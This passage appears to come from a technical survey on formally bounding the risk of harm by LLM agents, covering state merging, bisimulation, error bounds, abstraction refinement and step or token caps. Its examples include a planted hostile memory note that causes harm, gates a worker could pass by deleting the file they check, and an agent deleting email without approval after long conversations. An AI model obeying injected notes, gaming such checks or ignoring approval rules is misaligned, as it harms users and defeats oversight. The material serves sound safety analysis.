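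The proof is by induction on the number of steps. The risk within zero steps depends only on the abstract state, as long as no abstract state mixes harmful and harmless configurations. Suppose the same is true of the risk within $k-1$ steps. The risk within $k$ steps from $c$ is a weighted average of its successors' risks within $k-1$ steps. Successors in the same abstract state have equal risks, and their total weight is the same for $c$ as for $d$. The two configurations therefore have the same risk within $k$ steps, so the small chain gives the correct risk at every horizon.

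Computer scientists call this condition *probabilistic bisimulation*. It also requires merged states to have the same labels, such as "harm". *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) reports that efficient algorithms can find the coarsest merging of this kind, and that model checkers such as Storm use it to shrink their models.

Bisimulation is sufficient for equal risk but not necessary. For example, suppose one agent waits one step and then tosses a coin to decide whether to book. A second agent tosses the coin first, stores the result and acts on it one step later. Both produce the same traces with the same probabilities, but they are not bisimilar, because after one step the second agent's future is settled and the first agent's is not. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) gives a small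 chain of this kind. An analyst who insists on bisimulation may therefore keep more states than are needed to answer the safety question.

A more serious problem for agents is that the condition is fragile. Spork and colleagues point out that even an infinitesimal change to one probability can stop two states from being bisimilar. Rewording the prompt is probably enough to break the condition, so a chain that includes a language model's policy will rarely be lumpable.

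Leaving the agent's choices open removes this difficulty, because then only the environment has to satisfy the condition. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, make this assumption about the environment. In the notation used above, it reads

$$\Pr\big(\alpha(h')=t \,\big|\, h, a\big) = P\big(t \,\big|\, \alpha(h), a\big),$$

where $h$ is the full history, $a$ the action taken and $h'$ the history one step later. The language model may use anything in the history to pick the action, but the history must not affect the outcome in any other way. A file system plausibly behaves like this, since it carries out a deletion in the same way whatever prompted it. If the outcome depends on which folder the agent is deleting from, the analyst has to record the folder in the abstract state or treat deletions in different folders as different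 actions. The booking agent's two configurations can now share a state, even though the language model is 20 times as likely to book without asking in one of them. In return, the maximum risk covers an agent that books without asking every time.

### Bounds from one-sided relations

When the environment's probabilities differ between merged configurations, the analyst can still bound the risk using *probabilistic simulation*. An abstract state simulates a configuration if it can match each of the configuration's probability distributions over next states. The abstract state may also have distributions that the configuration lacks, so the configuration need not simulate it in return. The sound model of the file agent in private folders and on the shared drive simulated the agent in this way. Such a model gives an upper bound on the maximum risk and a lower bound on the minimum risk.

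A high upper bound may mean that the agent is dangerous, or it may result from the merging alone. To tell these cases apart, Kwiatkowska and Parker describe an abstraction with two players. The first player picks which of the merged configurations the system is in, and the second makes the choices that were open in the original system. The probability of harm is an upper bound on the maximum risk if both players try to cause harm, and a lower bound if the first tries to prevent it while the second tries to cause it.

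For example, suppose the file agent can either ask the user or delete on its own judgement, and deleting on its own judgement does harm with probability 0.04. Asking repeatedly has a total risk of 0.025 in private folders and 0.10 on the shared drive. The upper bound on the worst policy's risk is 0.10. The lower bound is 0.04, because even in private folders the worst policy can delete at once. A gap this wide suggests that the model should include the type of folder. Kwiatkowska and Parker's case study looked at a sliding window protocol, which controls how many messages a sender may have in transit. The two bounds were equal there and so gave the exact answer, even for versions too large to check directly.

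Another way to account for the detail lost in merging is to replace each transition probability with an interval wide enough to include its value in every merged configuration. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) uses such intervals for systems with continuous states, such as a pendulum or a planar robot. At every step, an imagined opponent can pick any distribution that fits the intervals. This is sound, but the intervals can be much looser than a list of the original distributions.

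Suppose one configuration of a file agent does harm with probability 0.01 per turn and stays unconfirmed with probability 0.90. Another does harm with probability 0.04 and stays unconfirmed with probability 0.10. In both, the agent otherwise gets confirmation and finishes safely. A model that keeps both distributions gives a maximum risk of $0.01/0.10 = 0.10$. If the model keeps only an interval for each probability, the opponent can combine the higher probability of harm with a high probability of staying. The probability of confirmation is at least 0.09, so the worst combination is 0.04 for harm, 0.87 for staying and 0.09 for confirmation, which raises the bound to $0.04/0.13 \approx 0.31$.

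Meng and Liu (2023), in *Robustly Complete Finite-State Abstractions for Control Synthesis of Stochastic Systems*, note that interval abstractions contain unnecessary transitions whose effect is hard to quantify. They prove that a fine enough finite abstraction can keep this effect within any chosen tolerance. Their proof relies on nearby states behaving similarly, which may not hold for an agent's transcript, because changing one word, such as "keep" to "delete", can change everything that follows.

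### A hostile note that the model leaves out

A merged model can fail badly, as an invented example shows. In 5% of runs, an agent's memory contains a note with a hostile instruction, and each visit to the agent's work state then causes harm with probability 0.8. The other 95% of runs cause no harm. The analyst doesn't know about the note and uses one abstract state for all the agent's work.

The analyst fits a Markov chain to 1,000 recorded runs, each lasting ten visits or until harm occurs. The 950 safe runs contribute 9,500 visits. The 50 affected runs last an average of 1.25 visits, or 62.5 in total, and nearly all end in harm. The estimated probability of harm per visit is therefore $50/9562.5 \approx 0.0052$, and the chain's risk over $k$ visits is $1-(1-0.0052)^k$. The true average risk is $0.05\,(1-0.2^k)$.

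| Visits | True risk, all runs | True risk, affected runs | Risk in the fitted chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.05 | nearly 1 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.05 | nearly 1 | 0.41 |

The chain gives the correct risk for ten visits because the data came from ten-visit runs. It understates the risk for a single visit by a factor of nearly eight and overstates the risk for a hundred visits by a factor of eight. A run with no harm in its first three visits almost certainly has no hostile note and will stay safe, but the chain cannot represent this, so it assigns the same risk of 0.0052 to every later visit. It also assigns a ten-visit risk of 0.05 to a run with a hostile note, although harm in such a run is nearly certain.

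An analyst who knows that the probability of harm varies, but not why, can build an MDP in which the scheduler sets it to 0.8 or 0 on each visit. This model is sound, but its maximum risk over ten visits is $1-0.2^{10}$, or nearly 1. That bound also applies to the 95% of runs that are safe, so an analyst relying on it would reject an agent whose average risk is 0.05.

Adding the predicate "memory contains the hostile note" fixes the model. The work state splits in two, with starting probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95. Configurations merged into the same state now have the same probability of harm, and the chain gives the correct risk for every number of visits, both on average and for each kind of run. If attackers later plant the note in 20% of runs, the analyst only has to change the starting probabilities. But if the agent can pick up the note during a run, for instance from a web page, the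 model also needs a transition between the two work states.

### How much error near-misses cause

Merged configurations will often have similar probabilities without being exactly equal. A common measure of the difference between two distributions is their *L1 distance*, the sum of the absolute differences over all next states:

$$\|Q-Q'\|_1 = \sum_{s'} |Q(s')-Q'(s')|.$$

Suppose this distance is at most $\eta$ for any two histories that share an abstract state and take the same action. Moving a probability of at most $\eta/2$ between next states then turns one distribution into the other, because each move adds to the distance twice, once at the state the probability leaves and once at the state it enters. All future risks lie between 0 and 1, so this changes the average future risk by at most $\eta/2$.

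Now let $e_k$ be the largest error in the finite model's risk over $k$ steps. The error has two sources, the difference in the next step's distribution and the error that already exists in the risks over the remaining $k-1$ steps. This gives

$$e_k \le e_{k-1} + \tfrac{\eta}{2}, \qquad e_0 = 0, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad e_T \le \tfrac{T\eta}{2}.$$

With $\eta = 0.02$, the risk is off by at most 0.1 over 10 steps and 0.5 over 50. At 100 steps the bound reaches 1 and gives no information. In the hostile-note example, the distance between the affected and unaffected distributions is 1.6, so the bound is 0.8 after one visit.

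Baheri and Wei prove a version of this result for agents whose choices are left open and whose probabilities come from logs. The analyst sets a tolerance $\eta$ in advance and then compares it with the logs. Baheri and Wei widen the set of distributions the model allows at each step by $\eta$ and recompute the worst case. The new bound holds for every controller that takes only permitted actions, and it exceeds the old one by at most $T\eta/2$.

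The recomputed bound can be much tighter than the one obtained by adding $T\eta/2$. For the original file agent with $\eta = 0.02$, the worst allowed change moves 0.01 from confirmation to harm, so the probability of harm per turn becomes 0.03. The total risk rises from 0.05 to $0.03/0.40 = 0.075$, even with no limit on steps. Adding $T\eta/2$ instead would give a bound of 0.55 at 50 steps. Nazeri and colleagues likewise prefer to include the variation in the transition probabilities, because error bounds that accumulate over time become too loose for long runs.

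Earlier work on approximate bisimulation had established similar bounds for Markov chains. If the probabilities of moving into any set of abstract states differ by at most $\varepsilon$, Bian and Abate prove that the probabilities of any event within $k$ steps differ by at most

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k \le k\varepsilon.$$

An L1 distance of $\eta$ corresponds to $\varepsilon = \eta/2$. For $\eta = 0.02$, the bound is 0.096 at 10 steps and 0.39 at 50, slightly better than the linear bound. Spork and colleagues describe a chain that reaches the bound exactly, so improving it requires knowing more about the system.

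With no limit on steps, similar behaviour at each step does not alone guarantee similar risk. An agent that never does harm and one that does harm with probability 0.001 per step behave almost identically at each step, but if both run forever their risks are 0 and 1. Spork and colleagues report a bound that still holds in this setting if the model marks the states from which harm is impossible. The error in the risk is then at most $\varepsilon$ times the expected number of steps before the run reaches harm or one of these safe states. The file agent takes 2.5 turns on average, so with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ its risk can be off by at most 0.025, which equals the increase from 0.05 to 0.075.

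Error bounds can also remain useful over long horizons if the difference per step is tiny. *Sound approximate and asymptotic probabilistic bisimulations for PCTL* (2021) compares a real padlock with an ideal, unbreakable one. The two differ by about one part in 100,000 per step, so the real padlock can be treated as unbreakable over 1,000 steps with an error of about 0.01. An analyst would need to know an agent's probabilities with similar precision to get a useful bound for a run of that length.

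Merging configurations by comparing them one pair at a time can put very different configurations in the same state. If 101 configurations have probabilities of harm of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, each is within 0.01 of its neighbours, but merging all the neighbours puts a safe configuration in the same state as one that is certain to cause harm. To prevent this, the tolerance has to hold between every two members of a group. Spork and colleagues prove that deciding whether two states can belong to the same group under this stricter rule is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves such problems efficiently in all cases, whereas exact bisimulations are much easier to find.

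A tolerance that looks small can also be large compared with a rare harm. With $\eta = 0.02$, a probability of harm of 0.001 could really be 0.011, eleven times as high. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, give a related example for chains in which the time between moves is random. Two changes fall within the same tolerance on transition rates, but one raises a rate from 10 to 11 and barely affects the system, while the other cuts the probability of a move towards the goal from 1/2 to 1/21.

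### Refining a model from counterexamples

An analyst rarely knows in advance which predicates a model needs. *Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* starts with a coarse model and adds detail where a failed check shows that it is missing. In the hostile-note example, with an acceptable average risk of 0.06 over ten visits, the procedure could go as follows:

1. The analyst starts with the single predicate "harm has occurred" and builds the sound MDP, in which the scheduler can choose between a 0.8 probability of harm and no harm on each visit.
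2. The model checker finds a maximum risk of nearly 1. If it had found at most 0.06, the analyst could have stopped, because the bound would cover the real agent.
3. The checker returns a counterexample, consisting of a scheduler that always chooses 0.8 and the paths by which it reaches harm. The analyst works out how likely these paths are in the real system and gets a total of 0.05. The counterexample is *spurious*, meaning that the violation exists only in the abstract model.
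4. The analyst looks for the point where the model departs from reality. The scheduler has used the probability of 0.8 in configurations that contain no hostile note, so the analyst adds a predicate for the note and builds the model again.
5. The new model has a risk of 0.05, which is below the limit, and the procedure ends.

If the limit were 0.045 instead, the real agent would violate it, but no single path would prove this. Harm occurs on the first visit with probability $0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.04$ and on the second with probability $0.05 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.008$. Each probability is below the limit, but their sum is 0.048. In ordinary model checking, one bad run is enough to refute the claim that harm never happens. The probability of harm, however, is a sum over runs. *Probabilistic Abstractions with Arbitrary Domains* (Esparza and Gaiser, 2011) defines reachability using such a sum.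 A counterexample is therefore a set of paths whose total probability exceeds the limit, and in an MDP all of them must come from the same scheduler. Sometimes no finite set is enough. With no limit on visits, the agent's risk is exactly 0.05, so refuting the claim that it is below 0.05 requires all of the infinitely many paths to harm.

Kwiatkowska and Parker describe a variant that uses the two-player abstraction and needs no fixed limit on the risk. It computes the upper and lower bounds, splits abstract states if the bounds are too far apart, and repeats until the gap is small enough.

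Esparza and Gaiser give an example in which a small refinement makes the bounds on a probability exact. A program receives up to 100 packets over a connection that breaks with probability 0.01 at each attempt. If it breaks before the first packet arrives, the environment determines whether the repair succeeds or the program fails, so the highest possible probability of failure is 0.01. They group states by ranges of the packet count, and to keep the model small they replace a growing range with an unlimited one. Doing this immediately gave bounds of 0.01 and 1 on the highest failure probability, but waiting until the program had gone round its loop twice made both bounds 0.01.

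Adding predicates one at a time can be very inefficient. In another example, a tool called PASS went through all 100 rounds of a loop because it never found that a certain counter stays at or below 1, which an analysis using ranges found easily. An agent that keeps asking for confirmation could cause the same problem, with a new predicate for each ignored request. Step 3 is also much harder for an agent than for a program, because the analyst has to know how likely a path is in the real system. For a language model and its users, that probability usually has to be estimated from further runs.

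### An unlimited number of agents

Merging can also remove the number of agents from a model. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano study robot swarms whose size the designer doesn't know. Each robot follows one of a few templates with finitely many states, and they aim to prove a property for every possible number of robots. No algorithm can do this in all cases, so their procedure sometimes ends without an answer.

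Their model tracks the exact state of any agents that the property mentions by name. For the others, it records only which states contain at least one agent. If each agent has 20 states, there are only $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible sets of occupied states, regardless of the number of agents.

This loses information about when a state becomes empty. If an agent leaves the state "searching", the model doesn't record whether others are still there. The scheduler therefore chooses between a version of the move in which the state empties and one in which it remains occupied. Lomuscio and Pirovano prove that each transition in the abstract model has the combined probability of all the real transitions it represents. Every run of a swarm of any size then has a counterpart in the model, so an upper bound on the model's risk holds for all sizes. They built the method on top of PRISM and applied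 it to scenarios including robots foraging for food and channel jamming.

The method suits questions about a particular agent or a shared environment better than questions about whether any agent does harm. If each agent independently does harm with probability 0.01, the chance that at least one of 500 does so is over 0.99, and it approaches 1 as the number of agents grows. No abstraction can therefore give an upper bound below 1 that holds for every number of agents. The method also requires each agent to have finitely many local states, so an analyst must first make a finite model of any agent that can keep unlimited notes.

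### Merging histories to check rules

Some merges preserve which actions an agent is allowed to take but not how likely it is to take them. *Stateful CARS* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) uses such merges to generate runs that obey a fixed policy, such as a rule that an agent may issue a refund only after checking who owns the order. The method samples from the language model's distribution, restricted to runs that obey the policy. When it proves that a continuation of one history must break the policy, it excludes that continuation after every history with the same abstract state.

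For this to be correct, two merged histories must have exactly the same valid continuations. For a finite horizon and a deterministic environment, Shihab and colleagues give a condition that a program can check one step at a time. Merged histories must either both be finished, with the same verdict, or both be unfinished, with every action leading from both to the same next abstract state. The condition doesn't involve probabilities, so the method still gives the language model the full history whenever it needs the probability of an action. For example, the same refund may be valid after two histories even if the model is far more likely to issue it after one of them.

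They tested the method on a small customer-service task with five actions and at most six steps. Only 60 trajectories were valid, with a combined probability of about 0.003. The abstract state recorded whether the agent had authenticated the customer, read the order and checked its owner, along with the result of that check, the number of refunds and the steps left. They confirmed the merging condition exhaustively, and the resulting distribution matched the correct one to within rounding error. When they left the result of the ownership check out of the state, the method excluded every valid trajectory. They also prove that if a faulty merge excludes only some of the valid trajectories, the error in the final distribution equals the share of valid probability that it removes.

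Merging did not reduce the total number of sampling steps. A comparable method that stored its exclusions separately for each full history needed about 6% fewer. The calculation also still took a lot of computation, because the language model's probabilities depend on the whole history. With three actions available, the number of cases grew by a factor of 2.99 with each extra step. When Shihab and colleagues used a policy that depended only on a finite state, the number of cases grew in proportion to the number of steps.

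## Limits on steps, tokens and storage: what a bounded check proves

The other way to make an agent's model finite is to cap its steps, tokens or storage. Developers mostly set these caps to control costs, but the caps also help with verification. Each cap makes a different thing finite.

### How each cap works

For a cap on steps, the analyst adds a counter $k$ to the state. It starts at $T$ and falls by one at each step:

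$$(s,k) \to (s',k-1) \quad \text{if } k > 0, \qquad (s,0) \to (s,0).$$

Capping a model with $N$ abstract states at $T$ turns gives a model with at most $N(T+1)$ states, so the four-state file agent with a cap of ten turns has at most 44. The real agent is much harder to enumerate. If each step has ten possible outcomes, there are $10^{50}$ different runs of 50 steps.

A token budget limits the number of steps indirectly. Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, study agents that answer questions under one cap on tool calls, $B_{\text{tool}}$, and another on output tokens, $B_{\text{tok}}$. Their termination lemma assumes that no action increases either remaining budget, and that every turn of the loop reduces at least one of them by at least a fixed amount $\zeta > 0$. The loop then ends after at most

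$$\left\lceil \frac{B_{\text{tool}} + B_{\text{tok}}}{\zeta} \right\rceil$$

turns. To prove this, let $S_t$ be the sum of the two remaining budgets after $t$ turns. It starts at $B_{\text{tool}} + B_{\text{tok}}$, falls by at least $\zeta$ per turn and cannot go below zero. Adding tool calls to tokens is meaningless as a measure of cost, but it works for counting turns. The bound can be very loose. With the largest budget in their experiments, three tool calls and 500 tokens, a minimum of one unit per turn gives a bound of 503 turns. With one of the language models they tested, the runs that stayed within this budget used about two tool calls and 200 tokens on average.

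*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves the same result for a single budget and notes that it can fail if some steps use none of the budget or if the budget refills. Tokens come in whole numbers, so any step that uses tokens uses at least one. But a controller that keeps retrying a failed tool call without calling the language model uses no tokens, so a token budget alone will never stop it.

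A storage quota makes the number of possible file contents finite, but it does not end the run, because an agent can overwrite the same file forever. A quota alone also rarely makes checking feasible, because the number of possible contents is still enormous. One million bytes allow $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ of them, or about $10^{2{,}400{,}000}$. PRISM can handle $10^7$ to $10^8$ states on a typical PC, which corresponds to roughly three bytes of unrestricted storage.

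### Proofs that agent loops end

Several papers from 2026 prove that agents with caps stop. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) defines a small formal language for describing agents and proves that a ReAct loop with a cap of $n$ steps ends within $n$ iterations, even if the language model never calls the tool for finishing. The proof is by induction on the cap, which drops by one each time the loop continues. It assumes that every call to the language model or a tool eventually returns. Liu checked the paper's proofs with the proof assistant Coq.

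Liu states the theorem for loops in general, but the proof assumes that each iteration continues the loop at most once. If each iteration could continue it twice, to handle two subtasks in turn, the loop would still finish, but the cap would limit the depth of nesting instead of the number of steps. A cap of 20 would then allow up to $2^{20}-1$ iterations, or about a million.

Liu also proves that the total cost is at most $n$ times the cost of the most expensive call. For example, 20 steps at \$0.01 per call cost at most \$0.20. The bound counts one call per step, but a ReAct step normally involves both a language model and a tool, so an agent with paid tools could exceed it.

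Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, consider loops in which a worker, typically an agent, attempts a task and a separate check, called a gate, decides whether to accept the result. With a cap of $m$ attempts, the loop ends after at most $m$, provided each attempt ends. They then connect such loops into a workflow in which a failure at a late stage can send work back to an earlier one and restore the attempts already used there. If stage $v$ allows $m_v$ attempts and the workflow may send work back $R$ times, the total number of attempts is at most

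$$(R+1)\sum_v m_v.$$

Five stages with ten attempts each and $R=2$ give a maximum of 150 attempts. $R$ has to be a single count for the whole workflow. If each stage had its own count, two stages could keep sending work back to each other forever.

In tests of a single loop capped at ten attempts, the number of attempts matched the prediction for all nine workloads, and the two that needed more than ten stopped at ten. But an attempt can contain any number of tool calls, so a cap on attempts does not limit the number of actions a safety check has to cover.

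Similar results exist for other designs. *FAOPs* (Shanghooshabad, 2026) treats agent workflows as typed programs that cannot call themselves. They could still loop or wait indefinitely, so a separate extension limits loops, external calls and waiting. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) proves that a loop of drafting and criticism ends within a fixed number of rounds whatever the drafts contain, but it does not prove that the drafts converge.

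These theorems are about termination and cost, and none of them involves an unsafe set. An agent that deletes its user's files on the first turn and then stops would satisfy them, because it terminates quickly and costs little. A gate may not prevent this, because it runs after the worker has acted. Bhardwaj and colleagues also found 47 gates in their own released code that passed when what they were supposed to check was missing, so a worker could pass such a gate by deleting the file it checks.

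### Caps and run lengths in practice

According to *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), the frameworks AutoGen, LangGraph and CrewAI provide termination conditions, recursion limits or iteration caps, but these work only if they cover the path by which the agent repeats itself. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that Microsoft's Agent Framework limits iterations per request. That limit would not stop an agent that keeps triggering new requests. DeepSeek's agent software, released in August 2026, caps the number of rounds but does not yet limit tokens, cost or elapsed time.

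Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, measured how many turns five models took to resolve GitHub issues, with a cap of 160. The averages were 12 turns for Claude Opus 4.7, 21 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 22 for GPT-5.2 Instant, 37 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 63 for Qwen3 235B. For search questions, the averages ranged from about 2 to 10. Newer models have since replaced most of these, and longer tasks presumably take more turns.

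Individual runs can be much longer than average, so a check of these agents would need a horizon of 160 to cover every run the cap allows. The agents' own estimates can't replace a cap, because in all four environments that Lin and colleagues tried, all five models underestimated their remaining costs more often than they overestimated them.

### From the risk by step T to the eventual risk

If the controller enforces a cap of $T$ steps and nothing can go wrong afterwards, the risk by step $T$ is the whole risk. Otherwise, the analyst needs to know how much risk remains. Call a state *live* if harm has not yet happened but still can. Then

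$$\Pr(\text{harm by } T) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{harm ever}) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{harm by } T) + \Pr(\text{live at } T).$$

The lower bound holds because harm by step $T$ is one way for harm to happen. The upper bound holds because any run in which harm happens after step $T$ must be in a live state at step $T$.

In the file-agent example, only the unconfirmed state is live, and the agent is still in it after $T$ turns with probability $0.6^T$. At $T=5$ this probability is 0.078, so the eventual risk lies between 0.046 and 0.124. At $T=10$ the risk lies between 0.050 and 0.056. The same recursion gives both bounds, with the unconfirmed state's starting value set to 0 for the lower bound and 1 for the upper.

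An analyst who can't tell which of a real agent's states are live can count every unfinished run as live. If 2% of runs are still going at the horizon, the upper bound is 0.02 above the risk up to that point. This assumes that finished runs can do no more harm.

For an MDP, the recursion that starts at 1 still gives a sound upper bound, but it may never decrease. Suppose the file agent can also wait, which leaves the state unchanged. A scheduler that always waits never does harm, but its run stays live, so the bound remains at 1 even though the true maximum is 0.05. Model checkers can avoid this by first merging states that a scheduler can cycle among forever.

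### An agent that never stops

Suppose a service agent answers requests indefinitely and does harm with probability 0.02 at each step. It has the same risk per step as the unconfirmed file agent, but no safe state in which to finish. The probability that it has done harm by step $T$ is $1-0.98^T$.

| Steps checked | Bounds on eventual risk, file agent | Bounds on eventual risk, service agent |
|---|---|---|
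| 5 | 0.046 to 0.124 | 0.10 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.050 to 0.056 | 0.18 to 1 |
| 50 | 0.050 to 0.050 | 0.64 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.050 to 0.050 | 0.87 to 1 |
| No limit | 0.05 | 1 |

The file agent spends an average of 2.5 turns unconfirmed, with a 0.02 risk of harm on each, so its total risk is $2.5 \times 0.02 = 0.05$. The service agent keeps taking the same risk until it does harm, which happens after 50 steps on average. A ten-step check correctly gives a 0.18 probability of harm within ten steps, but that figure badly understates the risk over a month of operation. For an agent like this, a limit on the risk over a stated period is more useful. For example, keeping the risk below 1% over 10,000 steps requires a risk of no more than about one in a million per step.

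Harm can become certain even if the steps are not independent. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, consider an agent that, after any safe run so far, has a probability of at least $\epsilon_k$ of doing harm at step $k$. If the sum of the $\epsilon_k$ is infinite, the agent eventually does harm with probability 1. With a constant $\epsilon$, the probability of harm within $n$ steps is at least $1-(1-\epsilon)^n$.

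Whether a falling risk eventually leads to certain harm therefore depends on how fast it falls. If the risk per step starts at 0.02 and halves at each step, the total probability of harm never exceeds 0.04. If the risk is $0.02/k$ at step $k$, the sum is infinite and harm is eventually certain, but its probability is only about 0.10 after 100 steps and 0.25 after a million. An analyst who looked only at the first hundred steps could mistake this agent for one whose total risk levels off.

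### When a bounded check settles the question

A bounded check is most informative about the eventual risk when runs soon reach an *absorbing* safe state, meaning one that they never leave. Majumdar, Mallik and Soudjani (2020), in *Symbolic Controller Synthesis for Büchi Specifications on Stochastic Systems*, note that linking risks over finite and infinite horizons requires knowing the absorbing sets. Grover, Křetínský and colleagues (2020), in *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes*, find that in MDPs with continuous states, upper bounds that converge to the true probability need more assumptions than converging lower bounds do, and absorption is one of the extra assumptions.

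Sometimes the analyst only needs to know whether harm is possible at all. In a finite model with $N$ states, a shortest path to harm never visits a state twice, so it has at most $N-1$ steps. If harm is impossible within $N-1$ steps, it is impossible at every horizon. Researchers call a horizon long enough to rule out harm at all longer ones a *completeness threshold*.

The number of steps a check must cover can be much smaller than $N-1$. The slot-filling booking agent has about 7.5 million combinations of slot values, but if it can set any one slot per step, it can reach every combination from the empty form within four steps. A fifth step makes the booking, so a five-step check is enough to tell whether the agent can ever book without confirmation.

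There is usually no such threshold for the probability of harm. The file agent's risk rises at every step and never quite reaches 0.05. But the analyst can choose a tolerance and calculate how many steps it takes to bring the gap between the two bounds below it. For the file agent, a tolerance of 0.001 requires 14 steps.

In models with infinitely many states, the gap between the bounds may never close. A Markov chain is *decisive* if, with probability 1, a run eventually does harm or reaches a state from which harm is impossible. The probability of being live then falls to zero and the bounds meet. Every finite chain is decisive, but the agent with nested subtasks may not be. In the earlier example, it finished the entire job with probability $2/3$. Suppose it does harm only when it finishes, by sending out a flawed report. In the other third of runs it never finishes, yet harm remains possible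 at every step, so the lower bound approaches $2/3$ while the upper bound stays at 1.

A finite model also allows a proof of safety over an unlimited number of steps. In *AI Harness*, Zhong and Zhu (2026) start with all the acceptable states and repeatedly remove any state from which the controller cannot guarantee that the agent will stay within the remaining ones. Because the number of states is finite, this procedure ends. From any state that is left, the controller can keep the agent safe forever, whatever the language model proposes. They separately check whether the agent reaches its goal in finite time, since a controller can keep the agent safe by stalling.

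### Caps that exist only on paper

A model with a cap of $T$ steps is unsound if the real agent can take more. Bhardwaj and colleagues found this kind of error in their own software after they had proved their theorems. All 69 of their loops declared a time limit, but the program checked it only before each attempt. One loop with a 120-second limit ran a single attempt for more than 300 seconds, until an unrelated default setting stopped it.

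The unenforced limit had hidden a second mistake. In 65 of the loops, the limit was 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, but real agents took a median of 48 seconds per turn. Once the program enforced the limits, these loops could not have done their work with a real agent, so the authors had to recalculate the limits. To test for this kind of error, they ask what would fail if somebody deleted the code that enforces the limit.

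A cap on repair rounds can also fail when the program restarts. If the program keeps the count only in working memory, a crash resets it to zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore read the count from a permanent log.

Token budgets can overrun because the length of a response is unknown in advance. Fang and colleagues subtract tokens from the budget after each action and count a run that exceeds it as a failure. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) instead routes every call through a gateway outside the agent. Before each call, the gateway reserves enough tokens for the full prompt and the longest response allowed. Interrupted tasks can resume only by drawing on a shared pool that never refills. The budget holds if the agent has no other route to a language model, the provider enforces the maximum response length, and nobody has tampered with the gateway. However, the gateway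 limits only how many tokens the agent uses, so the agent can still order a harmful deletion with a single short call.

### Harm after the cut-off

An agent's actions can take effect after it stops. For example, a file agent capped at ten steps could use step nine to schedule a deletion for midnight. A model that treats "stopped" as an absorbing safe state would classify this run as harmless. The analyst must either keep modelling the environment after the agent stops or show that none of the agent's permitted actions have delayed effects.

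The cut-off can itself cause harm. For example, an agent may empty a folder to restore its contents from a backup, then reach the cap before restoring them. Bhardwaj and colleagues reserve part of the time limit for the worker to write a handover note. The note helps someone else continue the work, but it doesn't restore the folder. The controller could instead treat emptying and restoring as a single action, or start only if enough steps remain for both.

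### Memory carried into the next run

Limiting the length of each run does not limit what the agent does over its lifetime. Suppose the file agent saves the note "the user has confirmed" and starts work on a different folder the next day. If the note doesn't say which folder it refers to, the new run begins in the confirmed state, and the agent deletes files without asking. A check that starts with an empty memory does not cover this run.

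Shen and colleagues tested a related failure in 103 scenarios without any attacker. In one scenario, the user tells the agent to get approval before deleting any email. The agent cleans the inbox safely, and after a long, unrelated conversation the user asks it to resume without repeating the rule. When the intervening conversation was long and the rule was not repeated, GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 12.4% of cases. The rate was 1.0% both when the intervening conversation was short and when the user restated the rule after a long one. An analyst who tested only short histories would have understated the risk after long ones by a factor of about 12.

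*Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) points out that many safeguards also reset with each run while the agent's memory persists. If failures are independent, a 5% risk of failure per run gives a more than 50% chance of at least one failure in 14 runs.

The analyst can treat all the runs as one long run whose horizon is the total number of steps. The analyst can also compute the risk of one run from the worst memory it could start with. If that risk is at most $p$, the risk over $N$ runs is at most $1-(1-p)^N$, even if the runs influence one another. If the worst memory makes $p$ close to 1, the controller has to restrict or erase what the agent carries over.

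### How small allowances add up

The same arithmetic applies to steps. Suppose an analyst can show that the risk at each step is at most $\epsilon$, whatever has happened before. The risk over $T$ steps is then at most

$$1-(1-\epsilon)^T \le T\epsilon.$$

The table gives the first of these bounds for the shortest and longest average runs that Lin and colleagues measured on GitHub issues, for their 160-turn cap, and for ten runs at that cap.

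| Steps | $\epsilon = 0.01$ | $\epsilon = 0.001$ | $\epsilon = 0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.11 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| 63 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| 160 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.016 |
| 1,600 | over 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

An allowance of 1% per step permits a risk of 80% after 160 steps and almost 100% after 1,600. If the model also merges configurations imperfectly, the error term $T\eta/2$ grows with the number of steps too. To keep the risk of a 160-step run below 1%, the allowance has to be about 1 in 16,000 per step.

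However, only steps that can do harm need an allowance. If deleting files is the agent's only dangerous action and the controller permits at most five deletions per run, an allowance of 0.01 per deletion limits the total risk to 0.05, no matter how many other steps the agent takes. A cap on dangerous actions can give a much tighter bound than a cap on steps, provided the list of dangerous actions is complete.

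## Exhaustive checking of a policy on a known environment

A worst case over all schedulers can be far higher than the risk of the policy that a developer actually deploys. If the analyst has a complete model of the environment, it is possible to compute the exact risk of that one policy. The analyst writes the environment as an MDP and builds a Markov chain from it by querying the policy:

1. Start in the initial state, describe it to the policy and record the action the policy picks.
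2. Add that action's possible next states to the chain, with their probabilities from the MDP, and ignore all other actions.
3. Do the same for each new state until no unvisited states remain.
4. Pass the chain to a model checker.

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, built a tool that does this for language models, with Storm as the model checker. Their policy has three parts:

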